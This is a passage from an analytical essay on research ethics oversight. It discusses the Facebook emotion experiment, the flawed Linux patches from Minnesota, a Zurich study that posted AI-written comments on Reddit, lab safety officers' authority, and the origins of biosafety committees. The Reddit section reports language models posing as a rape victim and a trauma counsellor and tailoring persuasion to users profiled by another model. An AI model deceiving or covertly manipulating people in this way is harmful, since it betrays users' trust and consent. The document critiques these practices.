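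Cornell's IRB decided that it had nothing to review. The Laboratorium's blog post *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) includes the university's explanation that Facebook had conducted the research independently and Hancock had seen only results, so he was not "directly engaged in human research". Cornell described the academics' part as initial discussions, analysis of the results and work on the paper, but the paper credits all three authors with designing the research. Both descriptions could be true if the initial discussions covered the design, in which case the board's decision depended on who had handled the users' data rather than on who had helped plan the experiment. Michelle Meyer, a professor cited in VentureBeat's *Cornell University*, agreed that federal policy did not require the board to review the study.

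PNAS itself required an author's IRB to have approved any research on people. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, said that the ethics had worried her too. But she understood from the authors that Cornell's board had approved the work as a "pre-existing dataset", and she thought the journal should not second-guess the board. She told Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in published research, that the term normally means that someone is analysing data already collected, often by somebody else. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), gave a different account in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He wrote that the authors had stated that the project did not fall under Cornell's programme for protecting research participants, which Cornell later confirmed. Fiske therefore believed that the board had approved the work, when Cornell had decided that no review was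 needed.

The case shows a gap in jurisdiction. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data. Cornell's board did not examine the experiment because Facebook had run it, and the journal relied on Cornell's board instead of examining the experiment itself. Nothing in the public record suggests that the authors divided the work this way to escape review. But an academic who wanted to escape review could do so by helping a company plan an experiment that his university would have to review if he ran it himself.

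The researchers' main defence was that every user had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy on joining, which they said constituted informed consent. Kramer added that the experiment had held back only a small percentage of posts, for one week. Fiske also mentioned the argument that Facebook filters the feed all the time anyway. This is reasonable as a point about risk, because engineers who change the feed to increase advertising revenue may affect people's moods just as much, and no IRB examines their work. It is much weaker as a defence of the consent, because users who accept general terms on joining learn nothing about a particular experiment. *Emotional Contagion*, from Bit by Bit, a textbook on social research in the digital age, lists the critics' two main complaints as the lack of any further consent and the lack of meaningful ethical review by a third party.

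### Flawed patches for Linux

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on servers, phones and many other devices. Anyone may propose a change to its code, called a patch, and experienced developers called maintainers decide which to accept. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent maintainers five patches from two accounts with false identities, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. In the method, which the researchers called "hypocrite commits", a contributor offers a small repair that also introduces a hidden flaw. They wanted to show that an attacker could use it to plant a security hole in widely used software.

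The researchers, Kangjie Lu and his student Qiushi Wu, did not apply to the university's IRB beforehand. In a December 2020 clarification, they wrote that they had not thought of the project as human research because it examined the process for handling patches, not the behaviour of individuals, and collected no personal information. They consulted the board after readers of the paper's abstract objected. By their account, the board agreed that this was not human research and gave them a letter of exemption.

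Much computing research can use this "not human subjects" exit because it usually studies a system, and the people are part of how that system works. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual *about whom* an investigator obtains information. Lu and Wu could say that they were learning about Linux's defences. But those defences consist largely of maintainers reading code, so whether a flawed patch gets through depends on whether a particular person notices the flaw. Whatever the data were about, the researchers were deceiving these people and using up their working time. On any reading, the definition also leaves out the people with the most to lose, who would have run the flawed code if a patch had got through.

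If the researchers' account is right, they misjudged the rule but did not set out to avoid it. They used the false names to deceive the maintainers, not the IRB, and the IRB reached the same conclusion they had. They said they did not ask the maintainers' permission because a warning would have made the maintainers look out for bad patches and spoiled the test. They also said they had pointed out each flaw before anyone could add the code to the kernel. An inquiry by the Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that supports the kernel's development, also found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of Linux, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

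Lu and Wu released their paper in February 2021, but a different project set off the reaction in April. Patches from a separate Minnesota project, which was meant to find bugs automatically, angered Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, and he banned the entire university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. Developers also began removing the university's earlier patches, nearly 400 of them going back to 2018, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. Within days the advisory board announced that the vast majority seemed to have been sent in good faith, as Corbet (2021) reported in *A statement on the UMN mess*, and developers stopped removing most of them.

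The Linux Foundation wrote to the university on April 23 asking for full disclosure of the flawed patches and withdrawal of the paper. The researchers apologised the next day (University of Minnesota, *Linux incident*) and then withdrew the paper from the security conference that had accepted it. The department also apologised, calling the project "inappropriately designed" (University of Minnesota, *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings*, 2021).

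### AI-written comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum had 3.8 million users in 2025, according to the Washington Post (Ho, 2025). Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who had obtained an ethics review at the University of Zurich posted comments on the forum written by large language models. They posted 1,783 of these comments, according to the AI news site The Decoder. Their accounts posed as ordinary people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

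Some of the comments were tailored to the person they answered. A second model guessed that person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers found that the AI was three to six times as successful as humans at changing people's minds.

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to the university's statement in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not follow its rules and still run the experiment as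 planned. They ran it anyway, and the university said that such recommendations were not legally binding.

The University of Zurich committee has weaker powers than an American IRB. Its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), provide for a positive, negative or conditionally positive opinion, but contain no procedure for stopping a study that ignores it. Yet when the researchers wrote to the forum's moderators in March 2025, they described the study as approved by the university's IRB and quoted an approval number. The moderators could not tell from this that the committee had also advised the researchers to follow the forum's rules.

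The researchers also changed the study after the review. The committee had considered arguments based on people's values, but during the experiment the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it. This resembles the workaround of departing from an approved plan, though the rules make it less clear that the change was a violation. The researchers had used a group application, which covers several related studies and may leave details open. Under the rules of procedure, researchers with such an application "should" report a change if it means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on the faculty's ethics checklist that they had answered "no" to before. A covert experiment would already have needed a "yes" on whether people would take part unknowingly. Profiling the same people makes the experiment more intrusive but does not obviously change any of the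 other answers.

The university has also disputed that the experiment was its own. It told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she did not know whether to investigate the university or individuals. If the university's account is right, the researchers ran the study outside the institution that had issued their ethics opinion, and no committee was responsible for checking what they did.

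Of the three cases, this one has the clearest element of deliberate evasion. The researchers admitted knowingly breaking the forum's rules, and they went ahead against the committee's advice. But they submitted the study for review and told the moderators about it afterwards. The committee was weak mostly because the rules let the researchers treat its advice as optional.

The researchers argued that the social importance of the topic justified disobeying the forum's rules, that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. The moderators replied in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that OpenAI had recently tested the persuasiveness of its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone who had not consented. This is a good but incomplete answer to the claim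 that the topic required deception, because a test on stored posts can't show whether the person who wrote the original post would have changed their mind.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, accepts that researchers sometimes have to do without consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she gives her conditions: the risk must be low, no other method can answer the question, the knowledge must be worth it, and participants must learn the truth as soon as possible and be able to withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. But she admits she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. The models wrote their material during the experiment, so a committee could not read it in advance as it could a questionnaire,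 and the only people checking it were the researchers, who wanted the study to succeed.

### How outsiders punished the researchers

The moderators complained to the university and wanted it to prevent publication. The university issued the principal investigator a formal warning, but the committee's chair replied that the committee had no legal authority to block publication. The university added that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal and the insights important. On April 26, 2025, the moderators told the forum's users what had happened. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer announced that the company was preparing formal legal demands. By April 29 the researchers had decided not to publish, apparently because of public anger and the legal threat. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*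 reports that the university said they made this decision "of their own accord". The researchers later apologised.

In the Linux and Reddit cases, the people affected were organised and controlled something the researchers needed. Maintainers could refuse a university's code, and moderators could speak to millions of users and call on the platform's owner. Facebook's users had no such representatives, and the company that owned the platform was running the experiment. The only formal penalty in the Facebook case was the journal's expression of concern in July 2014. Verma wrote that the data collection "may have involved practices that were not fully consistent" with informed consent, but the journal did not retract the paper.

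Researchers can face consequences from the communities they study even when they have ethical approval. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes how a team led by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University retracted a paper based on Reddit posts after complaints, although the paper had reported ethical approval. The article also cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of the Reddit research it examined mentioned ethics review. Much of this research may therefore get no ethical scrutiny until the people studied complain.

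Punishment is a crude form of scrutiny, though. The Minnesota ban applied to everyone at the university, including people who had sent only honest fixes, and the maintainers had to spend time rechecking old code. Punishment also comes after the experiment and depends on someone finding out. Reddit had removed some of the Zurich accounts during the study for breaking its terms, but its chief legal officer said the company had not known about the research. The moderators learned of it because the study included a step in which the researchers told them. If the researchers had skipped that step, they might have escaped punishment altogether, so the next team has a reason to keep quiet.

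Requiring a community's permission would avoid some of these problems, but it would also give the community a veto. The r/changemyview moderators said they would have refused this study, although they had helped other researchers who asked first. Refusal seems reasonable when outsiders want to deceive a forum's members, but it is harder to defend when a company uses its terms of service to block a study of whether its product harms people. An ethics committee could tell these cases apart if it consulted the community and researchers had to follow its decision.

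### What the institutions changed

Kramer said in 2014 that Facebook had already improved its review process since the experiment and would take account of the public reaction, but the review stayed inside the company. At Minnesota, the computer science department suspended the research on the day it learned of the ban. The Linux advisory board's recommendations, summarised in *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, included an internal review of patches before submission and a guide to good practice for researchers, which the board would write with their help. These measures address the source of the conflict more directly than a change to the IRB would have, because experienced kernel developers can judge what a bad patch might do.

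Zurich's committee promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before experiments. The University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), which researchers fill in to decide whether to apply for review, includes a question on whether a study conflicts with the norms of a platform or group. The notes mention online platforms with their own rules and advise working with their representatives, but researchers may still depart from local rules if they weigh and justify the ethical implications. A very similar checklist from the Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät (2022), apparently an earlier version, had no such question.

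Other parts of the system are no stricter. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), issued five months after the scandal, still allows group applications, which can run for up to four years, for studies that researchers have not fully planned. Researchers also still decide whether a change needs a new application. The checklist has become weaker in one respect. In the 2022 version, a researcher who answered "yes" to any of the ethical questions had to apply to the committee, but in the 2026 version an application is only "recommended". The documents do not show when or why the faculty changed the wording, so the change may be unrelated to Reddit.

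## Laboratory safety officers and the scientists they inspect

An ethics committee reads a research plan but seldom sees the work. Laboratory safety officers can enter the lab and look in the bins, but they usually rank far below the scientist who runs it. Safety professionals in the American Chemical Society discussed this problem in DCHAS's *Constructing Consequences* (2021). They were discussing an article in which the organisational scholar Ruthanne Huising and the sociologist Susan Silbey argued that the academic freedom professors value looks like mismanagement, "if not anarchy", to regulators.

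### Two groups of officers in the same laboratories

Huising (2015), in *To Hive or to Hold?*, compared two groups of safety officers at a large American research university that she calls Eastern. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones, such as viruses and toxins. Both groups helped scientists obtain licences from the university, trained them and inspected their laboratories. Most members of each group had a master's degree. Researchers in 71 laboratories used both kinds of material and so dealt with both groups. Huising followed the officers five days a week for four months, then came back several days a month for almost two years.

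The university set up the physicists' group in 1949 and the biosafety officers' group in 1977, and the two had divided their work differently from the start. The physicists did everything themselves. At least once every two weeks they checked each laboratory with a Geiger counter and took wipe samples from the floors and sinks. They also delivered supplies, took away the waste and cleaned up after accidents. The biosafety officers kept the expert work, such as preparing research plans for the university's biosafety committee, and left the rest to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories themselves. Most researchers saw the officers once a year, at an inspection or a training session.

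This arrangement caused no trouble until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected Eastern in 1999 and found no clear system for managing compliance. The university agreed to create one and hired managers to move routine oversight from the specialists to the academic departments, which required the specialists to write down what they knew. Both groups complied only outwardly and carried on as before, so the safety staff were themselves decoupling their work from a procedure imposed on them.

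During Huising's fieldwork, researchers in the shared laboratories raised 13 issues about the biosafety officers' advice and took 11 of them to managers. They raised seven issues about the physicists' advice and settled all of them inside the laboratory. Many of the issues raised about the two groups were nearly identical, such as how to throw away contaminated needles or why a licence took several weeks.

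Managers used the complaints to find out how the biosafety officers worked. They made the officers write standard procedures, had them change some rules to suit the researchers, and then gave departments much of the routine oversight. They also gave the job of disposing of biologically contaminated needles and glass to the physicists, who accepted it in return for more staff and money.

### How menial work produced authority

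Huising attributes the difference to scut work, hospital staff's term for menial tasks that a less qualified person could do. Professionals usually try to pass such work to others because it is dirty and hides their expertise. At Eastern, doing it gave the physicists relational authority, the ability to get people to follow instructions willingly. Their formal powers alone did not give them this ability.

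Collecting the waste gave the physicists a reason to enter each laboratory every couple of weeks, and they used these visits to learn how each group worked. One physicist with 40 years' experience looked for tension. He thought people made mistakes when they were about to publish or close to a discovery, so he visited them more often then. The physicists also learned which researchers were new, who had slept through the training, and who would respond better to teasing than to a threat.

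The biosafety officers studied research plans, laboratory websites and leading journals. They knew the science well, but not always the everyday problems of doing it. One gave the wrong answer when a graduate student asked how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioisotopes. Another found a six-pack of beer in a laboratory fridge during the holidays and went straight to the PI, treating it as a serious matter. The physicists knew that researchers in most laboratories hide food and drink somewhere, and they dealt with it on the spot.

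The physicists knew what laboratories needed, so they could do favours for the scientists. They lent their own laboratory to a demanding professor who had lost space to building work, and moved his refrigerators for him. In return, he gave them information about his colleagues and other departments. At a meeting about moving several laboratories, staff spent 70 minutes discussing the chemical and biological materials, which the biosafety officers would not move themselves or trust students to move. A physicist then offered to pack and move all the radioactive material if the researchers followed a safety rule and stopped using it two days beforehand.

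Frequent visits also let the physicists correct people in private. One physicist found a contaminated needle loose in the rubbish, and the researcher responsible blamed the training. He listened, told her to remove the needles from the bag herself, and arranged for the whole laboratory to be retrained within a week. She kept complaining, but to him rather than to the managers. The biosafety officers found similar mistakes at their annual inspections and issued formal reprimands. Researchers who had been confused about the rules for needles resented this and complained to the managers.

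The physicists and the biosafety officers both required laboratory doors to stay closed, and researchers hated the rule. One said she would have to get up about 40 times a day, and that opening doors while carrying chemicals made a spill more likely. The physicists heard these protests in person, sympathised, repeated the rule and came back over the next few days to check. They also had to struggle through the same doors with their carts. The biosafety officers reprimanded people once a year and did not know how unpopular the rule was. When the matter reached the managers, the officers admitted that no regulation required the rule and that it rested on their own professional judgment. The university dropped the biosafety officers' rule and replaced the signs.

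### Complaints, accidents and workload

Huising's account explains why researchers complained to managers about one group and not the other, but it does not show that the physicists made anyone safer. Before the reform, recorded accidents and other failures did not differ between the two ways of working. She also did not measure how often researchers followed each group's instructions, so researchers could have liked their physicist and still ignored his instructions after he left.

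The physicists saved researchers a lot of work, which could explain the result without any personal relationship. For biological waste, a laboratory had to buy the bins and bags, sterilise the waste, label it and put it out for collection. People would complain more about an officer who assigns these chores than about one who does them. The university could have tested the two explanations separately by having biosafety officers visit some laboratories every two weeks without collecting waste, and giving other laboratories free collection without extra visits. If the visits alone reduced complaints, the relationship would matter apart from the work saved.

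The materials may have mattered too. Huising considers the known risks broadly similar, but a physicist can use a Geiger counter to show a researcher that a bench is contaminated, and a biosafety officer has no such instrument for a virus. Researchers had also complained about the biosafety officers for years without consequences for the officers, but the managers wanted to take over the specialists' work, so they had a motive to collect complaints.

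Relational authority can also protect the officers from scrutiny. Researchers reasonably asked the physicists why doors had to stay closed if the radioisotopes were already locked in a fridge, but because the physicists dealt with the question in the laboratory, no manager ever examined their rule. One physicist said that fixing a problem on the spot left "no record" and kept relations good, but it also means that nobody can see when ten laboratories are making the same mistake. Huising presents this independence from managers mostly as an advantage for the profession. It may also benefit the public when managers would put convenience ahead of safety, but it is a disadvantage when the officers are wrong.

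Frequent visits also take a lot of staff time. Eastern had well over 200 laboratories using biological materials. Visiting 200 of them every two weeks would take 5,200 visits a year, compared with 200 for annual inspections.

### What can go down the drain

The EPA inspectors had recorded more than 3,000 violations in five days, and both sides considered all but one of them minor. The serious one was that Eastern had no uniform practices and nobody could say who was responsible for what. As part of the reform, academic departments hired safety coordinators, generalists who would inspect laboratories and persuade researchers to correct problems. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) draws on six years of fieldwork to describe how the coordinators learned the job.

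The coordinators had little guidance. Their checklist required them to check whether chemicals were stored "appropriately" when not in use, but it didn't define appropriate storage or how long a bottle had to stand idle to count as not in use. Scientists wanted to know how much of a corridor had to be clear, because a city inspector had recently emptied a building over obstructions. When a coordinator asked a safety specialist, he couldn't give a general figure because he judged each corridor separately.

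The coordinators responded with what Huising and Silbey call relational regulation. They used their connections across the university to find out how people really worked, and tried to keep that work close to the rules without expecting perfect compliance. Huising and Silbey divide this into four practices and illustrate them with a researcher's question about what could go down the sink.

*Narrating the gap* meant that the coordinators told each other where the work differed from the rules. At their weekly meetings, they found they had heard conflicting accounts. One reported a specialist's advice that researchers should sterilise animal waste with bleach. The specialist had said that blood from some species could then go down the drain, but bleach could not. Another coordinator warned that this specialist knew biosafety but tended to overlook the rules on sewers and waste.

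In *inquiring without constraint*, coordinators asked anyone who might know, whatever that person's job. One coordinator's spouse told them that a 10% bleach solution was enough to decontaminate blood. They saw laboratory workers soak blood for anywhere from one to 30 minutes, and after further enquiries they settled on 20 minutes. Some scientists believed that the small sinks in their fume hoods drained into a purification system. One coordinator doubted this and checked through a contact in the facilities department.

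*Integrating pluralistic accounts* meant combining what different people knew. The coordinators learned that one old building had had a treatment facility, and that several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips to neutralise acid. Later renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others. The specialists had considered the plumbing when advising each laboratory but had not explained this. Scientists who moved to another building kept pouring chemicals down the drain as before and taught their students to do the same.

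*Crafting pragmatic accommodations* describes a sticker that hangs above laboratory sinks across the university. It lists 11 categories of substances that may go down the drain, and researchers must bottle everything else for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory and that this one would create more waste to collect. The coordinators accepted the extra waste because they thought people would follow a simple list more reliably, and they were still willing to adjust it for laboratories with special drains.

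The drains show why relying on trusted experts can be risky. The specialists' advice was correct for the building where they gave it, but without the reasons, nobody could tell when it stopped being correct. Huising's health physicists belonged to the same group of specialists and also refused to write down what they knew. Personal contact may get a researcher to follow a rule, but the university still needs a written explanation for when the researcher moves or the officer retires.

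Huising and Silbey think relational regulation needs at least three conditions: a credible threat of outside inspection, unscheduled time, and managers who leave people alone to investigate. The coordinators had all three. Their job description included only three scheduled duties, and they knew the EPA would return. In the seventh year after the settlement, the agency declared the university compliant. Some failures still happened, but the agency accepted this because Eastern could now detect and respond to them. The EPA's decision is an outside judgment of the system, which Huising's study of complaints lacked, but nobody measured what went down the drains before and after the sticker.

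The arrangement was also fragile. Some coordinators never joined the group, and several of them left within months. Senior administrators noticed that certain coordinators were excellent but attributed this to personal talent, not to the meetings and shared enquiries. A manager who did not know what the free time was for could easily have cut it.

### Rank and recorded violations

Silbey and two colleagues later looked at why some scientists ignore inspectors altogether. They begin with a death at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On December 29, 2008, Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician in Patrick Harran's chemistry laboratory, was transferring t-butyllithium, which catches fire in air, when it spilled from her syringe. She was not wearing a laboratory coat, and her synthetic sweater burned. She died 18 days later.

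Two months earlier, the university's safety staff had inspected the laboratory and told Harran that people there were not wearing the required coats. He did not correct the problem, and the staff did not go back to check. California's workplace safety agency concluded that he had disregarded "open and obvious dangers". Prosecutors brought felony charges against Harran and the university, but both reached settlements and neither was convicted. In 2015 the American Association for the Advancement of Science was about to make Harran a fellow but stopped after Sangji's family objected.

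The inspection had found the danger, but the follow-up failed. The researchers suspected that a scientist's power and status help explain such failures. They could not test that idea with one death, so they used inspection records from a large research university in the eastern US. It was probably Eastern again, judging by its safety system and the grants that paid for the research. The records covered 236 laboratories from 2006 to 2010 and contained 5,057 violations, from untidiness to faulty fume hoods and missing safety glasses, or about 6.6 per laboratory in each year with data. The same team inspected each laboratory throughout, using the same form, so a change of inspector could not explain differences in the results.

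The researchers measured status by whether the PI had tenure, and power by the logarithm of the research money the PI managed each year. They do not state the base, but the logarithm is probably natural, because the average logged value of 13.44 would then correspond to about $690,000 a year, which is plausible for a laboratory. In base 10 it would correspond to about $28 trillion. With natural logarithms, the coefficient of 0.664 means that doubling a PI's funding goes with about 0.46 (0.664 × ln 2) more violations a year. A PI with $2 million would have about one more violation a year than an otherwise similar PI with $500,000.

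| Comparison | Estimated difference in violations per year | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured and untenured PIs, with no other factors considered | +2.28 | Yes |
| The same, allowing for the PI's background, publications, laboratory size and department | +2.92 | Yes |
| The same, also allowing for funding | −0.82 | No |
| Twice the funding, across all laboratories | +0.46 | Yes |
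| Twice the funding, within the same laboratory over time | +0.55 | Only marginally |

Tenured PIs had more violations, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for funding. Tenured PIs also tended to have more funding (a correlation of 0.41), so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Some funding figures were missing, which reduced the sample and may explain part of the change. The results are consistent with funding mattering more than tenure, but they do not prove it.

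Comparing each laboratory with itself over time is the better test of whether money itself changes behaviour, because it removes the effect of a PI's permanent traits, such as carelessness. The coefficient was 0.80 with a standard error of 0.435, short of the usual threshold for significance. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to about 1.1 extra violations when funding doubles. The researchers nonetheless counted their hypothesis as confirmed. A further check found that laboratories had 5.6 more violations in years when their funding was in the university's top 5% than in years when it was below the median. This difference was significant, but few laboratories can have moved that far in five years, so it may depend on a handful of them.

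A simpler explanation than power is that a laboratory with more money can buy more chemicals and equipment, which gives inspectors more to find. The researchers allowed for the number of people and publications, but not for the quantity of hazardous material or the floor space. A higher total also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, because a messy bench and a broken fume hood each count as one violation.

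The team also held 105 interviews with safety staff, who described three ways in which powerful PIs avoided dealing with inspections. Some denied that the rules had anything to do with safety. One PI had received the same findings for several years and said he "didn't think they were important". Others disputed the facts. One professor sent an inspector a long and rather vicious email insisting that the problems in his laboratory did not exist. Still others left the matter to a student or laboratory manager and took no further interest. One inspector described a professor with a prestigious chair as "sort of untouchable", and the professor's laboratory manager said the safety training was not going to happen.

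These accounts come only from the inspectors. The IRB studies had the opposite bias, since they relied heavily on researchers with grievances against the board. A PI might reply that some of the inspectors' findings really were trivial. The interviewers found that persistent resistance came from a small part of the faculty.

The safety staff usually started with reminders and explanations, then threatened to involve someone more powerful. In one department, a third letter warned that the university would close the laboratory and tell its federal funders. PIs always responded to that letter, even though the university had never closed a laboratory for safety violations. The letter may have worked partly because, unlike an ordinary inspection report, it threatened the research itself.

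Sometimes the staff tried helping instead. One department head had repeatedly skipped the compulsory online safety training, so a coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he completed it. He criticised the text, learned some things about chemical waste, and suggested better ways of handling biological waste. This resembles the health physicists' approach, but the coordinator could only spend that much time on a few people. It also rewarded a powerful man for refusing by giving him personal help that a student who skipped the training could not expect.

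### Which rules scientists follow

Even scientists who care about safety do not follow every rule. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) reports on 17 months that Joelle Evans spent observing a large cancer and blood disease laboratory with 41 members. She followed many of them through their experiments as a newcomer would. From 230 events involving safety, she and Silbey identified 33 recurring practices and asked what each protected.

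The law mainly addressed dangers to people's bodies and to the environment. The scientists also worried about contamination that could ruin an experiment and careless behaviour that could destroy trust among colleagues who shared rooms and equipment. Fifteen of the 33 practices guarded against all four dangers, and the scientists expected everyone to follow all fifteen. Six legal rules covered fewer dangers, and the scientists treated these as matters of judgment. Nine practices were the scientists' own techniques, which no specific regulation required, such as capping tubes quickly to keep in toxic vapour. They followed the last three rules, including the requirement to keep corridors clear, mainly for show.

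A radioactive spill illustrates how seriously they took the first group. A researcher named Praveet (the names are pseudonyms) found the spill in an oven he let others use. The law requires anyone who uses radioactive material to sign a logbook, but the last signature was his. He emailed the whole laboratory, and some members started wearing the radiation badges they normally left off. The person responsible came forward and had to repeat the training. The laboratory's senior scientist said the radioactivity was low and the carelessness worried him more. The logbook was meant to help the university track radioactive material, but here the scientists used it to hold each other accountable.

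They were just as strict about announcing work with a virus that could infect humans through the skin. The rules required a sign on the door and a spoken warning, which the person using the virus repeated if a colleague did not nod. Nobody could see or smell the virus, so everyone in the room depended on the user to contain it and had reason to insist on the rules.

Laboratory coats protected only the wearer, and experienced scientists often went without them. They wore coats for especially dangerous work, and others took the coat as a sign to keep away. A newcomer who wore a coat all the time seemed not to know which materials were dangerous, and some colleagues mocked the habit. A laboratory saying was that coats were for when you were cold. A new doctoral student worried about using up her goodwill by always asking for a coat and glasses.

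Evans and Silbey interpret this as expert judgment, and some of the scientists' reasons were good. One pointed out that people would put on the required extra layers and then carry tubes of virus across the laboratory to a shared centrifuge, where a spill could endanger everyone. But Sangji's death shows that such judgment can overlook the rare day when a skilled person's technique fails. A coat is a precaution against that day, and years of uneventful work don't prove it unnecessary. Mockery also puts pressure on newcomers, who are the least able to judge the risk, though the senior scientist did stop newcomers working without coats in the room for growing cells.

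The match between the four dangers and full compliance is suspiciously perfect. Evans and Silbey classified the dangers partly by what the scientists said about them, and people who already take a rule seriously may find more reasons for it. "Full compliance" also describes what the scientists expected and enforced rather than everything they did, since the unsigned logbook was a violation. The study covered only one laboratory, so the pattern needs testing in others, ideally by listing what each rule protects before observing who obeys it.

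If the pattern holds, safety officers could persuade more researchers to comply by pointing out when a rule also protects their research. One scientist in the laboratory sprayed her workspace with ethanol mainly to keep her cells sterile, which also protected her colleagues. But officers cannot use this argument for every rule. Some waste harms only people outside the building, so a researcher can ignore the rules for disposing of it without ruining an experiment or losing a colleague's trust.

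### Biologists and chemists

Disciplines also differ in how they regard safety rules. Silbey (2019), in *Why do laws need to be practical?*, compared Eastern's biology and chemistry departments as the new safety system came in. The departments had similar risks and amounts of hazardous waste, and both eventually complied. But the chemists mostly treated safety as part of doing chemistry, while the biologists mostly treated it as one more institutional demand that they could hand to someone else.

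Silbey gives three reasons why chemists and biologists differ. First, chemists have protected their laboratories against fumes and fire for centuries, and their close ties with industry strengthened the habit. Molecular biology is much younger, and its industry grew up amid hostility to government regulation. Second, biologists usually employed permanent managers and technicians who could take over the safety work, while chemists relied on students and postdoctoral researchers who soon moved on. Third, organic and inorganic chemists try to produce a particular reaction and increase its yield, whereas biologists look for statistical differences in a population.

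The safety administrators adapted the details of the routine to each of the two departments, and Silbey thinks this is why scientists accepted a system of surveillance that they might otherwise have resisted. Nobody had planned this approach. The administrators had to satisfy the EPA without obstructing the research that gave the university its reputation, and they worked out the compromises one at a time.

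In the interviews about powerful PIs, delegation was a way of avoiding responsibility, but in biology it was a normal part of complying. The difference may lie in who gets the job. A permanent laboratory manager with the PI's support can get people to change what they do, while a student whose supervisor ignores the inspection report has little chance of doing so.

Silbey studied only two departments, so she cannot tell which of her three reasons matters most, or whether the flexible approach worked better than a uniform one would have. She also notes exceptions in both departments. A discipline's traditions do not guarantee safe practice either. Sangji worked for a chemist, in a laboratory where inspectors had already found people without lab coats.

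## Biosafety committees and research that could be misused

Eastern's biosafety committee, like those at other American universities, exists because molecular biologists asked one another to pause certain experiments. By 1973, researchers in California could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some of their colleagues feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories worldwide to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, as well as experiments that put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Scientists seem to have kept to the pause, although nobody was checking.

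### Rules written by the scientists they bound

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger. The least risky experiments would need little more than ordinary good practice, riskier ones would need special rooms and cabinets, and scientists would keep deferring a few. The meeting also recommended growing the DNA in weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. NIH based its June 1976 guidelines on these ideas and left much of the daily oversight to a committee at each institution.

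Biologists had several reasons to accept the guidelines. People who did such experiments had raised the alarm and shaped the rules, so nobody could easily dismiss the rules as the work of outsiders, which is how many social scientists saw the IRB system. Following the guidelines also let researchers end the pause and resume their work. The alternatives looked worse, too. Lawyers at Asilomar warned that injured people could sue the scientists, and Congress considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, though it passed none. NIH then repeatedly relaxed the guidelines as the feared accidents did not happen. Because so many reasons operated at once, we can't tell from this history how much it mattered that scientists had written the rules.

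In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, broke NIH rules while racing to clone the rat gene for insulin. It used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before NIH had certified it. The scientists said they had misunderstood the plasmid's status, destroyed the material and repeated the work with a certified one. The public learned of the breach months later from a report by Nicholas Wade in the journal Science.

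Critics such as the historian Susan Wright have argued that the organisers of Asilomar turned a political question into a technical one that only biologists could answer. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, and they invited almost nobody to speak for laboratory staff or people who lived nearby. The narrow agenda probably made it possible to reach agreement in four days, but it also meant that the committees at first had no duty to ask whether someone might misuse the results.

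In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at its universities and asked a board of residents, including a nurse and an engineer, to study them. Scientists feared that outsiders would stop the research altogether, but after months of hearings the board recommended letting it go ahead with some safeguards beyond NIH's. The city wrote this into law in February 1977. NIH added outside members to the local committees when it revised its guidelines in 1978.

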